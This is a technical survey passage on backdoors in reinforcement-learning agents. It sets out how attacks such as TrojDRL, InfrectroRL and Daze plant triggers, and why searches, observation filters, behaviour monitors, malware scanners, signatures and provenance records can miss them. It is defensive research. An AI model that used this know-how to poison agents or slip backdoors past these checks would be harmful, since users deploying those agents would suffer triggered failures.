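| Access before deployment | None to the training | None to the training, but practice against the victim or a copy | To the training or the weights |
| Knowledge at activation | The weights, or a substitute network | How to play the trained strategy | The trigger |
| Computation at activation | Usually a search for the right change | Running the trained opponent | None for a fixed trigger, but value estimates for BadRL |
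| Reliability | Depends on how well the change fits the network | Depends on the weakness the opponent has found | The attacker can measure it before releasing the agent |

Kiourti and colleagues require that the trigger not affect a clean agent, so that its effect on a backdoored agent can be attributed to the backdoor. In Breakout, a clean agent lasted at least as long on average with the patch on its screen as without it, while the backdoored agents soon lost a life. Guo and colleagues also tested agents trained only to be safe with the vases in the trigger arrangement. Across nine combinations of robot and training method, the average cost rose by at most 3.2, compared with 32.3 in the backdoored example above.

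Other results are harder to attribute to the backdoor. The baseline games in *BACKDOORL* are between two normal agents, so they don't show how a clean agent copes with an opponent that stands still. Liu and colleagues did check this for Pong in their later attack, and the clean agent coped well. TooBadRL selects the trigger value that pushes a still-clean policy furthest towards the target action. A clean agent may therefore respond to the trigger too, and part of the reported ASR may come from the trigger acting as an adversarial example rather than from the backdoor. Testing the same trigger on a clean agent would separate the two effects.

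The check shows only that this particular patch is harmless to a clean agent. A patch designed against that agent might still work. A fair comparison would give an attacker without a backdoor the same access after deployment, and the same time to prepare, as an attacker with one.

The objection is weakest when the attacker cannot alter the agent's observations directly. An attacker who can only move vases or drive a nearby car can produce few patterns, and most of them would not harm a clean agent. A backdoor lets the attacker choose in advance which of these patterns will trigger the harmful behavior. It also works only on the altered agent and its copies, whereas an adversarial example may also work on agents the attacker has never touched.

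## Can a backdoor be found or removed by examining the agent?

Sometimes it can. Several methods find or suppress the kinds of backdoor their designers had in mind, but each one relies on an assumption about the trigger or about how the backdoor got into the network. A failed search therefore doesn't show that an agent is clean. What a defender can try also depends on when they step in:

| When the defence acts | What the defender needs | Scratch-training scenario | Republished-model scenario |
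|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Measurements of the run, and clean runs to compare them with | The provider has the measurements but may lack clean runs | Only the attacker sees the extra training |
| On the finished policy | A simulator, and for some methods the weights | Provider, platform or user | Platform or user |
| By retraining | The weights, an environment and computing time | Provider, or a user with a copy | A user or platform with a copy |
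| At run time | Clean runs of the agent or a simulator, and computing time while it operates | Whoever operates the agent | Whoever operates the agent |

### Watching the training run

A provider can check stored rewards for impossible values, but attacks such as Q-Incept keep every reward within the normal range. Ma and colleagues propose a different warning sign, a *sharp* loss landscape, in which the training loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly. The attacker has to teach the agent a response from a few unusual states, usually with large rewards. Ma and colleagues argue that this causes abrupt, localised changes in the gradients, which make the loss landscape sharper.

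They tracked three properties of the network during training, with and without an attack, and measured the range between each property's highest and lowest values. With the attack, the range was 19.16% larger for effective rank (roughly, how many independent directions the network uses to represent states), 98.63% larger for the size of the weights and 635.22% larger for sharpness.

A few extreme runs can widen the range of sharpness even when most attacked runs look ordinary. A provider judging a single run would need to know how often clean runs look equally sharp. Ma and colleagues don't report this rate because they propose the idea without building a detector. They also note that sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single threshold to work, and that its other causes are poorly understood.

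Low sharpness doesn't rule out a backdoor either. SAM, the intervention that made backdoors more reliable in finished robot agents, reduced the sharpness caused by the attacks to an average of 2.11% of its original level. A provider who used SAM for ordinary reasons would therefore remove most of the warning sign. The four attacks in the study all edit stored transitions, so the results don't show whether Daze or SCAB, which don't change the stored rewards, would make the loss sharper.

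### Searching a finished agent for its trigger

Someone who has only the finished agent can act as an attacker and search for inputs that make it fail. An early method, *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), applies to two-player games in which the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent.

The defender freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent against it. The opponent moves for $N$ steps (40 against four-legged robots and 10 against humanoids) and then stands still for 50 more while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. Training the opponent means maximising

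$$-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^tR_T^{(t)}+\gamma^NR_S^{(N)}$$

where $R_T^{(t)}$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$. The last term is a bonus if the suspect agent breaks down during the waiting phase and a penalty if it doesn't.

For a humanoid, breaking down means falling over. For a four-legged robot, it means an unusually low total reward. The defender takes the negative of that total, $r$, and compares it with reference values from an agent whose backdoor is inactive:

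$$\text{anomaly index}=\frac{r-\text{median}}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the reference values from their median. With a median of 10 and a MAD of 2, a value of 25 has an index of about 5.1, which is above the limit of 4.

The waiting phase also helps distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. Almost any agent can lose to an opponent trained to beat it, but once the opponent stops moving, a clean agent may recover while a triggered agent keeps failing.

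Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each combination of robot and game. Because the starting position affects whether the backdoor activates, they repeated the search with different random seeds. One seed exposed about 80% of the backdoors in three of the four games, and three seeds exposed all of them. The search found no trigger in any clean agent.

Backdoors that made the agent freeze or act at random took more attempts to find than those that made it lose quickly. The lowest success rate per seed was 11.6%, on the four-legged robots. At that rate, 25 attempts would still find a trigger with probability $1-0.884^{25}\approx0.95$ if they were independent.

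In 2026, *Plan2Cleanse* replaced the trained opponent with a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many possible sequences of moves in a simulator and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each state in the tree, the search either tries a random move or a variation on the best move so far. It picks the variation from the region of moves that are closer to the best one than to any other move already tried. It then simulates what follows and updates the move's score:

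$$\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow -R_t+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Here $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward and $a_t$ is the opponent's move. A high score means the move can lead to a bad outcome for the agent. The defender replays the highest-scoring sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure.

The search needs a simulator but not the agent's weights. The researchers tested it on robot contests and on a simulated mobile network, where a malicious phone activates the backdoor in the network's controller. They built ten backdoored policies for each environment. The table shows how often the search found a trigger within 1,000 episodes, across 500 random seeds.

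| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Mobile network, trigger works almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger works sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Mobile network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The tree search was clearly better in four of the five cases. The text reports a lead in all five, but PolicyCleanse was slightly ahead on the easiest network. With the four-legged robots, PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves within 1,000 episodes of training. The tree search was also faster, needing an average of 46 simulation steps to find a trigger in the humanoid contest, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

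Neither method is guaranteed to find a rare trigger, and both normally rely on the agent's reward to recognise a failure. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) objects that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active. In *PNAct*, the backdoored robots' rewards usually rose when the trigger made them reckless, so a search for low rewards would move away from that trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* answers that a defender can score other outcomes, such as a fall or a lost connection. This works if the defender can specify the harmful outcomes in advance.

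For Atari games, *Plan2Cleanse* divides the screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time. If only one of the squares changes the agent's action when painted over, that square gets a vote. On 1,000 frames from each of four backdoored agents, the square with the trigger received 70% to 94% of the votes.

The percentages make this evidence look stronger than it is, because few frames produced a vote. The 93.3% result for one trigger comes from 14 votes out of 15. A clean agent tested in the same way gave one square 9 of its 18 votes. The researchers dismiss these votes because they come from less than 1% of the frames, but the 14 correct votes come from only 1.4%. The test also included some frames that contained the trigger, so it can locate a patch only after the attacker has started using it.

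A defender can also train a classifier on many agents known to be clean or backdoored to estimate the probability that a new agent has a backdoor. Acharya, Zhou and colleagues proposed such a classifier in 2023. It requires the suspect agent's weights and a labelled collection of agents, which a provider or user would rarely have. TrojAI, a United States government research programme on detecting backdoors, has produced benchmarks for this kind of test. Vyas and colleagues cite these benchmarks when they say that training the classifier takes an impractical amount of resources, but they give no detection rates, so their remark doesn't show how well the classifier works.

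### Retraining a suspect agent

A user with an editable copy of the agent can try to train the backdoor out. Simply continuing to train on clean data is unreliable, and it produced only small recoveries in the 2022 BAFFLE experiments. Retraining also does not help if the provider keeps using an altered component, such as TrojanentRL's buffer.

Retraining is more promising once the defender has found a trigger. In PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues take the recordings in which the agent failed and replace its actions with ones that lead to higher returns. They mix these corrected recordings with ordinary play and train the agent to copy both. The method requires 10,000 recorded games of clean play for the four-legged robots and 100,000 for each of the other tasks. About 1,500 recovered triggers were enough for most games, but on the four-legged robots more than 1,000 made the result worse.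 The method raised the winning rate by at least 3% compared with the further training that Wang and colleagues had tried in *BACKDOORL*.

BIRD and SHINE also cover triggers in the agent's observations. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tries to recover the trigger by solving an optimisation problem, then scores the result to decide whether the policy has a backdoor. If it does, BIRD trains the policy further in a clean environment. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, this further training targets the neurons most sensitive to the backdoor. The defender doesn't need the original training data but does need the weights and, according to *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), the value network.

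SHINE (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is for a defender whose agent is already operating in an environment where the trigger appears. The defender examines complete episodes to identify the affected steps, reconstructs the trigger from them, and retrains the policy so that the trigger no longer affects it. The method requires the agent's weights but no separate clean data. It cannot prevent the first attack, because it needs a complete episode in which the trigger has already appeared.

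Vyas and colleagues tested both defences on agents attacked with TrojDRL, which poisons training, and on agents attacked with InfrectroRL, which edits the finished weights. The table gives the average scores after the defence.

| Game | SHINE: TrojDRL | SHINE: InfrectroRL | BIRD: TrojDRL | BIRD: InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | -20.4 | 20.0 | -19.9 |
| Breakout | 330.0 | 5.0 | 275.0 | 16.9 |
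| Space Invaders | 545.0 | 190.0 | 548.0 | 263.5 |

Pong scores range from -21 to 21, so the defended TrojDRL agents won almost every point, while the defended InfrectroRL agents lost almost every point. Pong is the fairest comparison of the three games because both backdoors worked almost perfectly there before the defence. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the TrojDRL agents had taken the target action only about 27% of the time, so it is unclear how much of a backdoor there was for SHINE and BIRD to remove.

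The Space Invaders results for InfrectroRL are more mixed. After BIRD, the agent's episode scores ranged from 115 to 620, compared with an average of about 600 for a clean agent, so it performed about as well as a clean agent in at least one episode.

SHINE and BIRD were designed for backdoors that an agent learns from poisoned experience, and success against those doesn't carry over to a backdoor written into the finished weights. This matters most in the republished-model scenario, where the attacker can use either technique. A platform that applied BIRD to every upload could still host a Pong agent that loses when its trigger appears. Vyas and colleagues tested only these two defences, so their results don't show that every defence would fail. They recommend looking for unusual activity in the network's neurons instead, but offer no results for that method against InfrectroRL.

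The evidence that SHINE works is also mixed. Vyas and colleagues found that it worked against TrojDRL, but *Plan2Cleanse* could not reproduce its published improvements in Pong and Breakout, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with SHINE's first author. *Plan2Cleanse* therefore left SHINE out of its comparison.

### Cleaning the agent's observations

If the agent never receives the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed an early filter of this kind in 2022. The defender records states from clean runs and works out in which directions they vary most. Let $u_1,\dots,u_D$ be these directions, in descending order of how much the clean states vary along them. The filter keeps the first $d$ and discards the rest. Gao and colleagues write this projection as

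$$\text{Proj}_E(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}u_iu_i^\top s$$

where $E$ is the "safe subspace" of states. The agent then acts on $\text{Proj}_E(s)$ instead of $s$.

Suppose a robot has two speed sensors that always agree in clean runs, as in (5, 5) or (9, 9), so clean states vary only along the direction (1, 1). If a trigger adds 3 to one sensor and subtracts 3 from the other, (5, 5) becomes (8, 2), and projecting onto that direction restores (5, 5). But if the trigger is (9, 9), the projection leaves it unchanged, because that state also occurs in clean runs.

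The method's guarantee therefore holds only if the trigger lies in the discarded directions and ordinary states hardly vary there. Triggers that occur naturally in the environment can break the first condition. Vyas and colleagues cite later studies, including one of their own, in which the filter failed against more sophisticated triggers. Where the filter applies, it is still easy to use, since it requires clean observations but not the weights. In the *Plan2Cleanse* tests, the defender collected 12,000 clean steps to use it.

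In *Recover Triggered States* (2023), Chen and colleagues predict what the agent should observe next. They run the suspect agent in a clean environment and record about 50,000 steps. They use these steps to train a model $T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$ to predict each state from the previous state and action. After deployment, they compare each new observation with the prediction. If the difference is above a threshold, the agent acts on the prediction instead.

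A prediction can be close to the true state and still lead the agent to a quite different action. Training $T$ therefore minimises two errors at once:

$$\lVert s_t-T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\rVert_2+\lVert a_t-\pi(T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}))\rVert_2$$

The first term is the error in the state, and the second is the error in the action the agent would choose. The defender needs the policy's weights to use the second term in ordinary gradient training.

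| Defence | Performance kept, trigger at one step | Performance kept, trigger at two steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.57% | 4.74% |
| Model trained on the state error alone | 86.59% | 15.01% |
| Model trained on both errors | 101.7% | 95.49% |

The second term matters most when the trigger lasts, because the model then predicts from its own previous prediction and its errors build up. Chen and colleagues' headline figure, a loss of only 1.41%, matches the average of the two results in the last row. Two steps is a short attack, though, compared with the 20 steps the trigger stayed for in the BAFFLE experiments. The drop from 101.7% to 95.49% suggests that a longer attack would do more damage.

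The method works when someone tampers with the data before it reaches the agent, because the false observation then differs from the predicted one. If a nearby car performs the trigger, the observation is genuine. Replacing it with a prediction could also be dangerous, because the agent would ignore a car that is really there.

### Flagging unusual behaviour

Two methods from 2026 look for signs of an active backdoor in the agent's behaviour. PolicyGuard needs recordings of the suspect agent in a clean environment but not its weights. Guo and Huang use the recordings to train a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. For instance, with one training example, no noise and a standard kernel, the variance at distance $d$ from the example is $1-e^{-d^2}$, which rises from about 0.01 at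 a distance of 0.1 to 0.98 at a distance of 2.

The examples are state-action pairs, which a recurrent network first converts into a compact form that includes the episode's history. The model takes complete episodes as input, but a defender trying to stop a bad action has only the steps so far. Guo and Huang therefore splice those steps into stored normal episodes, calculate the variance at the current step in each, and average the middle half of the results. They treat the step as suspicious if this average is high.

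Guo and Huang tested this on seven games and report an average AUROC of 0.856 for triggers in the observations and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance. They report 0.868 and 0.878 on backdoors they call hard-coded, where PolicyCleanse and Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, scored close to 0.5. Like the InfrectroRL results, this suggests that searching for a trigger by optimisation can fail when the backdoor has an unusual form.

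A detector with an AUROC of 0.86 still raises many false alarms if triggers are rare. It might, for example, catch 80% of triggered steps while flagging 25% of normal ones. If 10 of 10,000 steps contain the trigger, the defender would get 8 correct alarms and about 2,500 false ones. Having a person check every alarm would be impractical, and overriding the agent each time would disrupt its ordinary work.

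The theory behind PolicyGuard also covers only part of what a defender needs. Guo and Huang show that the variance of a normal step approaches zero as the number of clean recordings grows. Reliable detection also requires the variance of triggered steps to stay high, but their result sets no lower limit on it. If the trigger makes an agent do something it also does in similar normal situations, there may be little to detect.

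BehaviorGuard uses the probabilities that the agent gives to its possible actions. In the version for a single agent, Yu and colleagues record the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$ over clean runs. At each later step, they work out how many standard deviations the current probability $p_k$ lies from its average, $z_k=(p_k-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$. With $K$ possible actions, the drift score is half the sum of the squares:

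$$\text{drift}=\tfrac12\big(z_1^2+z_2^2+\dots+z_K^2\big)$$

The formula adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If four actions each have an average probability of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score is 2 when every probability is one standard deviation from its average. It rises to about 35 when a trigger pushes one action to 0.97 and the others to 0.01.

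Yu and colleagues set the detection threshold at a score that only 5% of steps in clean runs exceed. When enough steps in a row exceed it, the defence may replace the agent's action with a reference action. The defence requires no retraining or knowledge of the trigger, but an attack that lasts only a step or two could be over before the defence responds.

The score compares each step with an average over all situations, so a clean agent that strongly favours an emergency manoeuvre could also set off the alarm. The method for choosing a replacement action is even cruder. For a single agent, it picks the most typical action at the same step number in a clean run, without an exact match to the current state. That might work in a game that unfolds in much the same way every time. On a road, the typical action for step 200 could be to accelerate, even when there is an obstacle in front of the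 car.

Yu and colleagues also report that backdoored policies drift even when no trigger is present, because learning the backdoor shifts the agent's action probabilities in general. Detecting this drift would require a baseline from a clean agent, since a baseline from the suspect agent's own runs would already include it. In the republished-model scenario, the original release could supply that baseline, but a user who has the clean original could run it instead.

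### Replanning suspicious steps

A defender with a simulator can search for a better action instead of falling back on a typical one. After Plan2Cleanse has found some triggers, it compares each of the opponent's moves with them. If a move is close to a known trigger, Plan2Cleanse simulates a few steps ahead from slightly altered versions of the agent's intended action and carries out the action with the highest simulated return. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual.

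In the humanoid contest, the backdoored agent won 34.7% of games against an opponent that used the trigger. Retraining with PolicyCleanse raised this to 39.7%, and replanning raised it to 53.3%. In the four-legged contest, retraining did better than replanning, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%. Replanning restored the simulated mobile network almost completely, to at least 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller.

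A clean agent won only 47.0% of games in the same humanoid test. Looking ahead gives an agent an advantage, so part of the gain in the humanoid result probably comes from better play rather than from suppressing the backdoor. Giving the clean agent the same planner would show how large that part is.

The researchers also compared several defences on two Atari games, using a patch as the trigger. Each Pong episode ended at the first point, so Pong scores lie between -1 and 1.

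| Defence | Pong: trigger | Pong: no trigger | Breakout: trigger | Breakout: no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | -0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Projection | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Neural Cleanse did more harm in Breakout than the backdoor did. The other three defences all worked, and the older projection filter had the best scores with the trigger present, which isn't surprising for a fixed patch that ordinary screens never contain. (BIRD and projection have exactly the same averages and standard deviations with and without the trigger. Either the games played out identically in both tests or the paper lists one set of results twice.)

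The comparison also understates the computation that replanning needs. BIRD used about 30,000 simulation steps in Pong, all before the agent was put back into use. Plan2Cleanse uses about 1,000 for every action it replans, so it reaches the same total after 30 interventions. In the mobile network, where it looks only one step ahead, a decision took 26.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, well within the limits for such controllers. For the humanoid robot, it needs about 2,000 simulation steps per decision, and the researchers don't report how long those take.

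Plan2Cleanse needs neither the agent's weights nor clean recordings, so it suits a user who can only query the agent. But it needs a simulator that is accurate over the next few steps and free of the attacker's influence. If the backdoor came from a rigged simulator, as in Daze, the defender would need a different simulator for the search and the replanning.

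## What can a platform that hosts agents check?

A platform can check who uploaded an agent and whether anyone has changed the file since its publisher signed it. These checks can detect an altered copy of a clean agent, but they are little help when the official release already contains a backdoor, because the uploaded file is then the one the publisher meant to release.

Usually, a provider trains an agent's policy and uploads it to a platform, which stores and lists it for users to download. In the scratch-training scenario, the attacker interferes before the upload, so the platform receives a backdoored agent from an honest provider and has no clean version to compare it with. In the republished-model scenario, the platform receives the clean original first and the altered copy later, so it holds both, though a user may find only the copy.

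Vyas and colleagues call the earliest compromised stage the *point of infection*. For TrojanentRL, this is when the provider adds the altered buffer to its training software. A platform that receives only the finished weights cannot inspect that stage.

| Check | Scratch-training scenario | Republished-model scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scanning | Misses a backdoor in the weights | Misses it too, unless the attacker also adds harmful code |
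| File hash | Matches, because the official file is the backdoored one | Differs from the original's hash |
| Publisher signature | Valid, because the honest provider signed the backdoored agent | Exposes a copy passed off as the original, but not a harmful version that someone openly publishes as modified |
| Build provenance | Makes some tampering with the training run much harder, but not the use of a rigged simulator, library or dataset | Shows that the copy did not come from the provider's training run |
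| Training records | May contain signs of the attack, if the provider kept them | Cover the original training, but not the attacker's additions |
| Behavioural tests | Reveal the backdoor only if the trigger, or something close to it, appears | The same, but with the original as a baseline |

### What Hugging Face shows for a trained agent

The Hugging Face Hub is a public platform for sharing models, including reinforcement-learning policies. According to Hugging Face, the team behind Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, hosts more than 150 trained agents there. *Hugging Face integration*, from the skrl library, describes a similar collection that can be used for benchmarking, recording data for offline learning, or initializing new agents. A backdoor in a shared agent could therefore spread, since a new agent that starts from its weights also starts with the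 backdoor.

Hugging Face offers two upload functions for Stable-Baselines3 agents. One evaluates the agent, generates a model card with a description and the training configuration, records a video of the agent, and uploads everything together. The other uploads only the agent's file. The uploader runs the evaluation in an environment they supply, so the score is the uploader's claim.

An attacker wouldn't have to fake a backdoored agent's score. The backdoored Lunar Lander agent that Ma and colleagues trained scores well when the trigger is absent, and a video of those runs would show ordinary landings.

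Stable-Baselines3's *Integrations* warns that users who download an agent must enable a setting that lets the file run code, and that they should first make sure they can trust the organisation behind it. The sample program then tests the agent for five episodes. Harmful code in the file is a real risk, but a backdoored policy without such code would load normally and, if the trigger did not appear, probably pass all five episodes.

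### Malware scanning looks for code

The setting exists because of *pickle*, a Python file format that stores an object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. The instructions can call functions, so just opening a malicious pickle file can run an attacker's program.

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository, and warns users about unsafe files (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). A file without a result may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. ClamAV, one of the scanning tools, is an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle exploits. For those, a second scan reads each pickle file without running it, lists the functions it imports, and highlights suspicious ones (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). Hugging Face calls this method "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

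The platform has since added scanners from two security companies. Protect AI's scanner looks for pickle, Keras and other file exploits, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for it. JFrog's scanner examines the code inside model files, because such code is not always malicious, according to the *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog. Users can apply a stricter rule themselves with Fickling, which blocks any import outside a list of safe ones, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

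These scanners address a real threat. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face. About a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the user's computer. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the flagged models.

Such a scanner cannot detect a backdoor in the weights, because the altered policy has the same layers as the clean one and can use the same imports. Only the numbers in the weights differ. In *Signing the Future* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, Mihai Maruseac says that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious and that users find out only by running it. He adds that models are so large that nobody would bother to inspect them.

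Size is a minor obstacle to inspecting many reinforcement-learning policies. The Lunar Lander networks in *Angel or Demon* have fewer than 10,000 weights. A person could look through all of them in an afternoon but still not learn how the agent reacts to a false tilt reading. Maruseac's other point is too optimistic about backdoors, because running the agent doesn't reveal a backdoor until the trigger appears.

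Scanning is more likely to catch SCAB, because the supplied opponent comes with extra code. But that code only controls moves in a game and might not match any known exploit. TrojanentRL's harmful code is in a training library, so a scan of the finished agent would miss it.

### Can a signature expose a republished copy?

A *hash* is a short string computed from a file. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a republished copy that an attacker has modified will not match the original's hash. But the user needs to get the original's hash from a source they trust, because the attacker can publish a matching hash next to his own file.

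A different hash also doesn't prove an attack, because honest further training changes the hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format. A platform that holds both files could subtract one set of weights from the other. InfrectroRL rewrites the connections of one neuron in each layer, so its changes might stand out. But an attacker who trains the agent further would change weights throughout the network, much as honest training does.

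A *digital signature* ties the hash to a publisher, who signs with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which one signature covers a list of hashes, one for each of the model's files. Changing any file on the list makes verification fail.

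Suppose a provider signs its lander, and an attacker uploads a backdoored copy under a similar name. If he leaves the provider's signature in place, verification fails because the weights no longer match. If he removes it, the copy looks like any other unsigned agent, and users will be suspicious only if they know that this provider signs its releases. If he signs the copy himself, the signature is valid but carries his identity, so the user must check who signed it. The OMS command-line tool takes the expected identity as an input when it verifies a signature made with Sigstore, a free signing service.

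Google (2025) recommends Sigstore because publishers don't have to look after a long-lived key. They sign with an existing online identity, and Sigstore records each signature in a log that anyone can audit.

Hugging Face also lets users sign the changes they make to a repository. Git, the underlying software, accepts any author name a user types in, so a signature helps confirm who made a change. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* lists three possible results: "verified", "unverified" and no status for an unsigned change. To get the "verified" badge, uploaders add their public key to their own account. An attacker can do the same, and the badge would then correctly show that the altered copy comes from the attacker's account. Hugging Face notes that a signed change guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe.

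The attacker could sign the copy in his own name instead of impersonating the provider, and publish it as "Lunar Lander, retrained for strong wind". Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this procedure for honest changes, with a new signature that extends the model's recorded history. The agent could still contain a backdoor from the retraining even if every claim in that history were true.

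The coalition, another industry group, also writes that signing "completely eliminated" the risk of a dishonest platform altering a model. This is true only for users who verify the signature and know who should have signed the model. Otherwise, a dishonest platform could replace the original weights and remove the signature.

### How far has model signing spread?

Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of the OMS software in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. According to Maruseac, version 1.1 came out around October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon as of July 2026.

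NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) names Google's Kaggle as the other major platform to adopt the format. Kaggle's upload software signs each model automatically, and Kaggle then verifies the signature. This protects a model from changes after the upload, but the software would presumably also sign an attacker's altered copy under the attacker's own name.

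Maruseac thinks machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch might one day verify a model's signature before loading it. This would also protect users who never check signatures themselves. In July 2026, he still listed adoption by platforms and frameworks as work to be done.

The next major version should put several signed claims about a model into one file. One claim might be that a model is a compressed version of another, which would help a platform link a copy to its original. The first proposal gives each claim its own line, and Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. An attacker who republishes an agent would have a reason to delete the one that names the original.

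The Coalition for Secure AI advises platforms to verify signatures after upload and before download, and to reject files that have invalid signatures or contain parts that are not on the signed list. The hashing this requires takes almost no time for reinforcement-learning agents, because their files are small.

### What if the official release contains the backdoor?

In the scratch-training scenario, an honest provider signs the backdoored agent, so the hash and the signature both match. Google says signing lets users trust a model "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised", and an attacker who interferes with the training breaks that assumption.

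The time of signing still matters for a related attack. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. If the training system signs the weights as soon as they are finished, the change will invalidate the signature. If the provider signs only at publication, the altered model will get the official signature.

Google (2023) proposed a further step for a compromised training process, which is to record how the model came about. The proposal builds on SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification that the software industry uses to protect the path from source code to finished program. Such a record is called *provenance*. It lists who built the program, by what process and from which inputs. SLSA's *Build* page defines four levels:

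| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the build happened | Mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the user's own build steps | Tampering during the build |

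If we treat a training run as a build, level 3 would make the SleeperNets attack much harder, because the intruder has to rewrite the memory of a training machine unnoticed. It would not stop Daze, where the provider has chosen the rigged simulator, the service runs the software it was told to run, and the record correctly names that simulator. For the same reason, it would not stop an attack through a bought-in opponent, an altered library or a poisoned dataset.

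A provider could demand provenance for those inputs too, because each is also a built product. SLSA rates a program separately from its components and recommends checking the components one by one. This would reveal a simulator that an outsider had altered after its release. But the specification doesn't cover producers who deliberately write malicious software, so a simulator maker who put the Daze code into his own source could still reach level 3.

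Provenance for datasets has the same weakness. C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing the origin of digital content, explains in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* how to attach a signed record to a dataset in a separate file. With such a record, the provider could detect edits made to a public dataset before it arrived, but BAFFLE's attacker may be the one who publishes and signs the dataset.

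Provenance records become more useful once someone has found the cause of a backdoor. Maruseac describes how GUAC, another OpenSSF tool, could collect these records, so that a user who marks a dataset as bad gets a list of all models trained on it. If a researcher found the hidden code in a simulator, a platform could use the records to warn everyone who had downloaded an agent trained in that simulator. Without them, the platform would have to rely on the uploaders' model cards to identify those agents.

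Providers could also share their training records. The platform could then look for impossible rewards, but it would miss the same attacks that a provider running this check would miss. An intruder who controls the training machine could falsify the records before they reach the platform.

A more expensive option is to train a second agent with a different simulator and different libraries. If those tools are clean, the second agent would provide the clean baseline that the scratch-training scenario otherwise lacks. The platform would have to compare the agents' behavior rather than their weights, because exploration is random and even two training runs without a backdoor usually end with different weights.

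### Could the platform test the agents itself?

A platform that ran its own evaluation would at least stop relying on the uploader's score. It would also catch poorly hidden backdoors, because the altered agent scores visibly worse than the original. These probably include many of the backdoors that Ma and colleagues added to finished robot agents.

To find a well-hidden backdoor, the platform has to hit on the trigger. For small tasks it could simply try many. Lunar Lander has eight sensor readings, so testing 20 false values for each gives 160 candidates. If the trigger uses three readings at once, there are 56 ways to choose them and 8,000 combinations of values for each choice:

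$$\binom{8}{3}\times 20^3=448{,}000$$

That is still feasible, since such a small network runs in far less than a millisecond. Trying every pattern on an Atari screen is not feasible, even if the platform already knows where the patch is, because nine pixels with 256 shades of grey each have $256^9\approx4.7\times10^{21}$ possible patterns. Trying values in coarse steps can miss a trigger like InfrectroRL's, which works only when the pattern matches almost exactly.

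The platform must then decide which reactions are suspicious, since a clean lander may also fire its engine when a sensor indicates that it is upside down. In the republished-model scenario, the platform can give the original model the same false readings. If the original varies its actions and the copy fires the main engine every time, the copy should be examined more closely. A version retrained without a backdoor may also react differently from the original, but there is no obvious reason for it to take the same action in every situation.

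For an official release, the best available comparison might be with agents that other people trained for the same task. Stable-Baselines3's collection could supply these for common tasks. The comparison would fail if those agents had learned in the same rigged simulator, and most companies' own tasks have no public agents to compare with.

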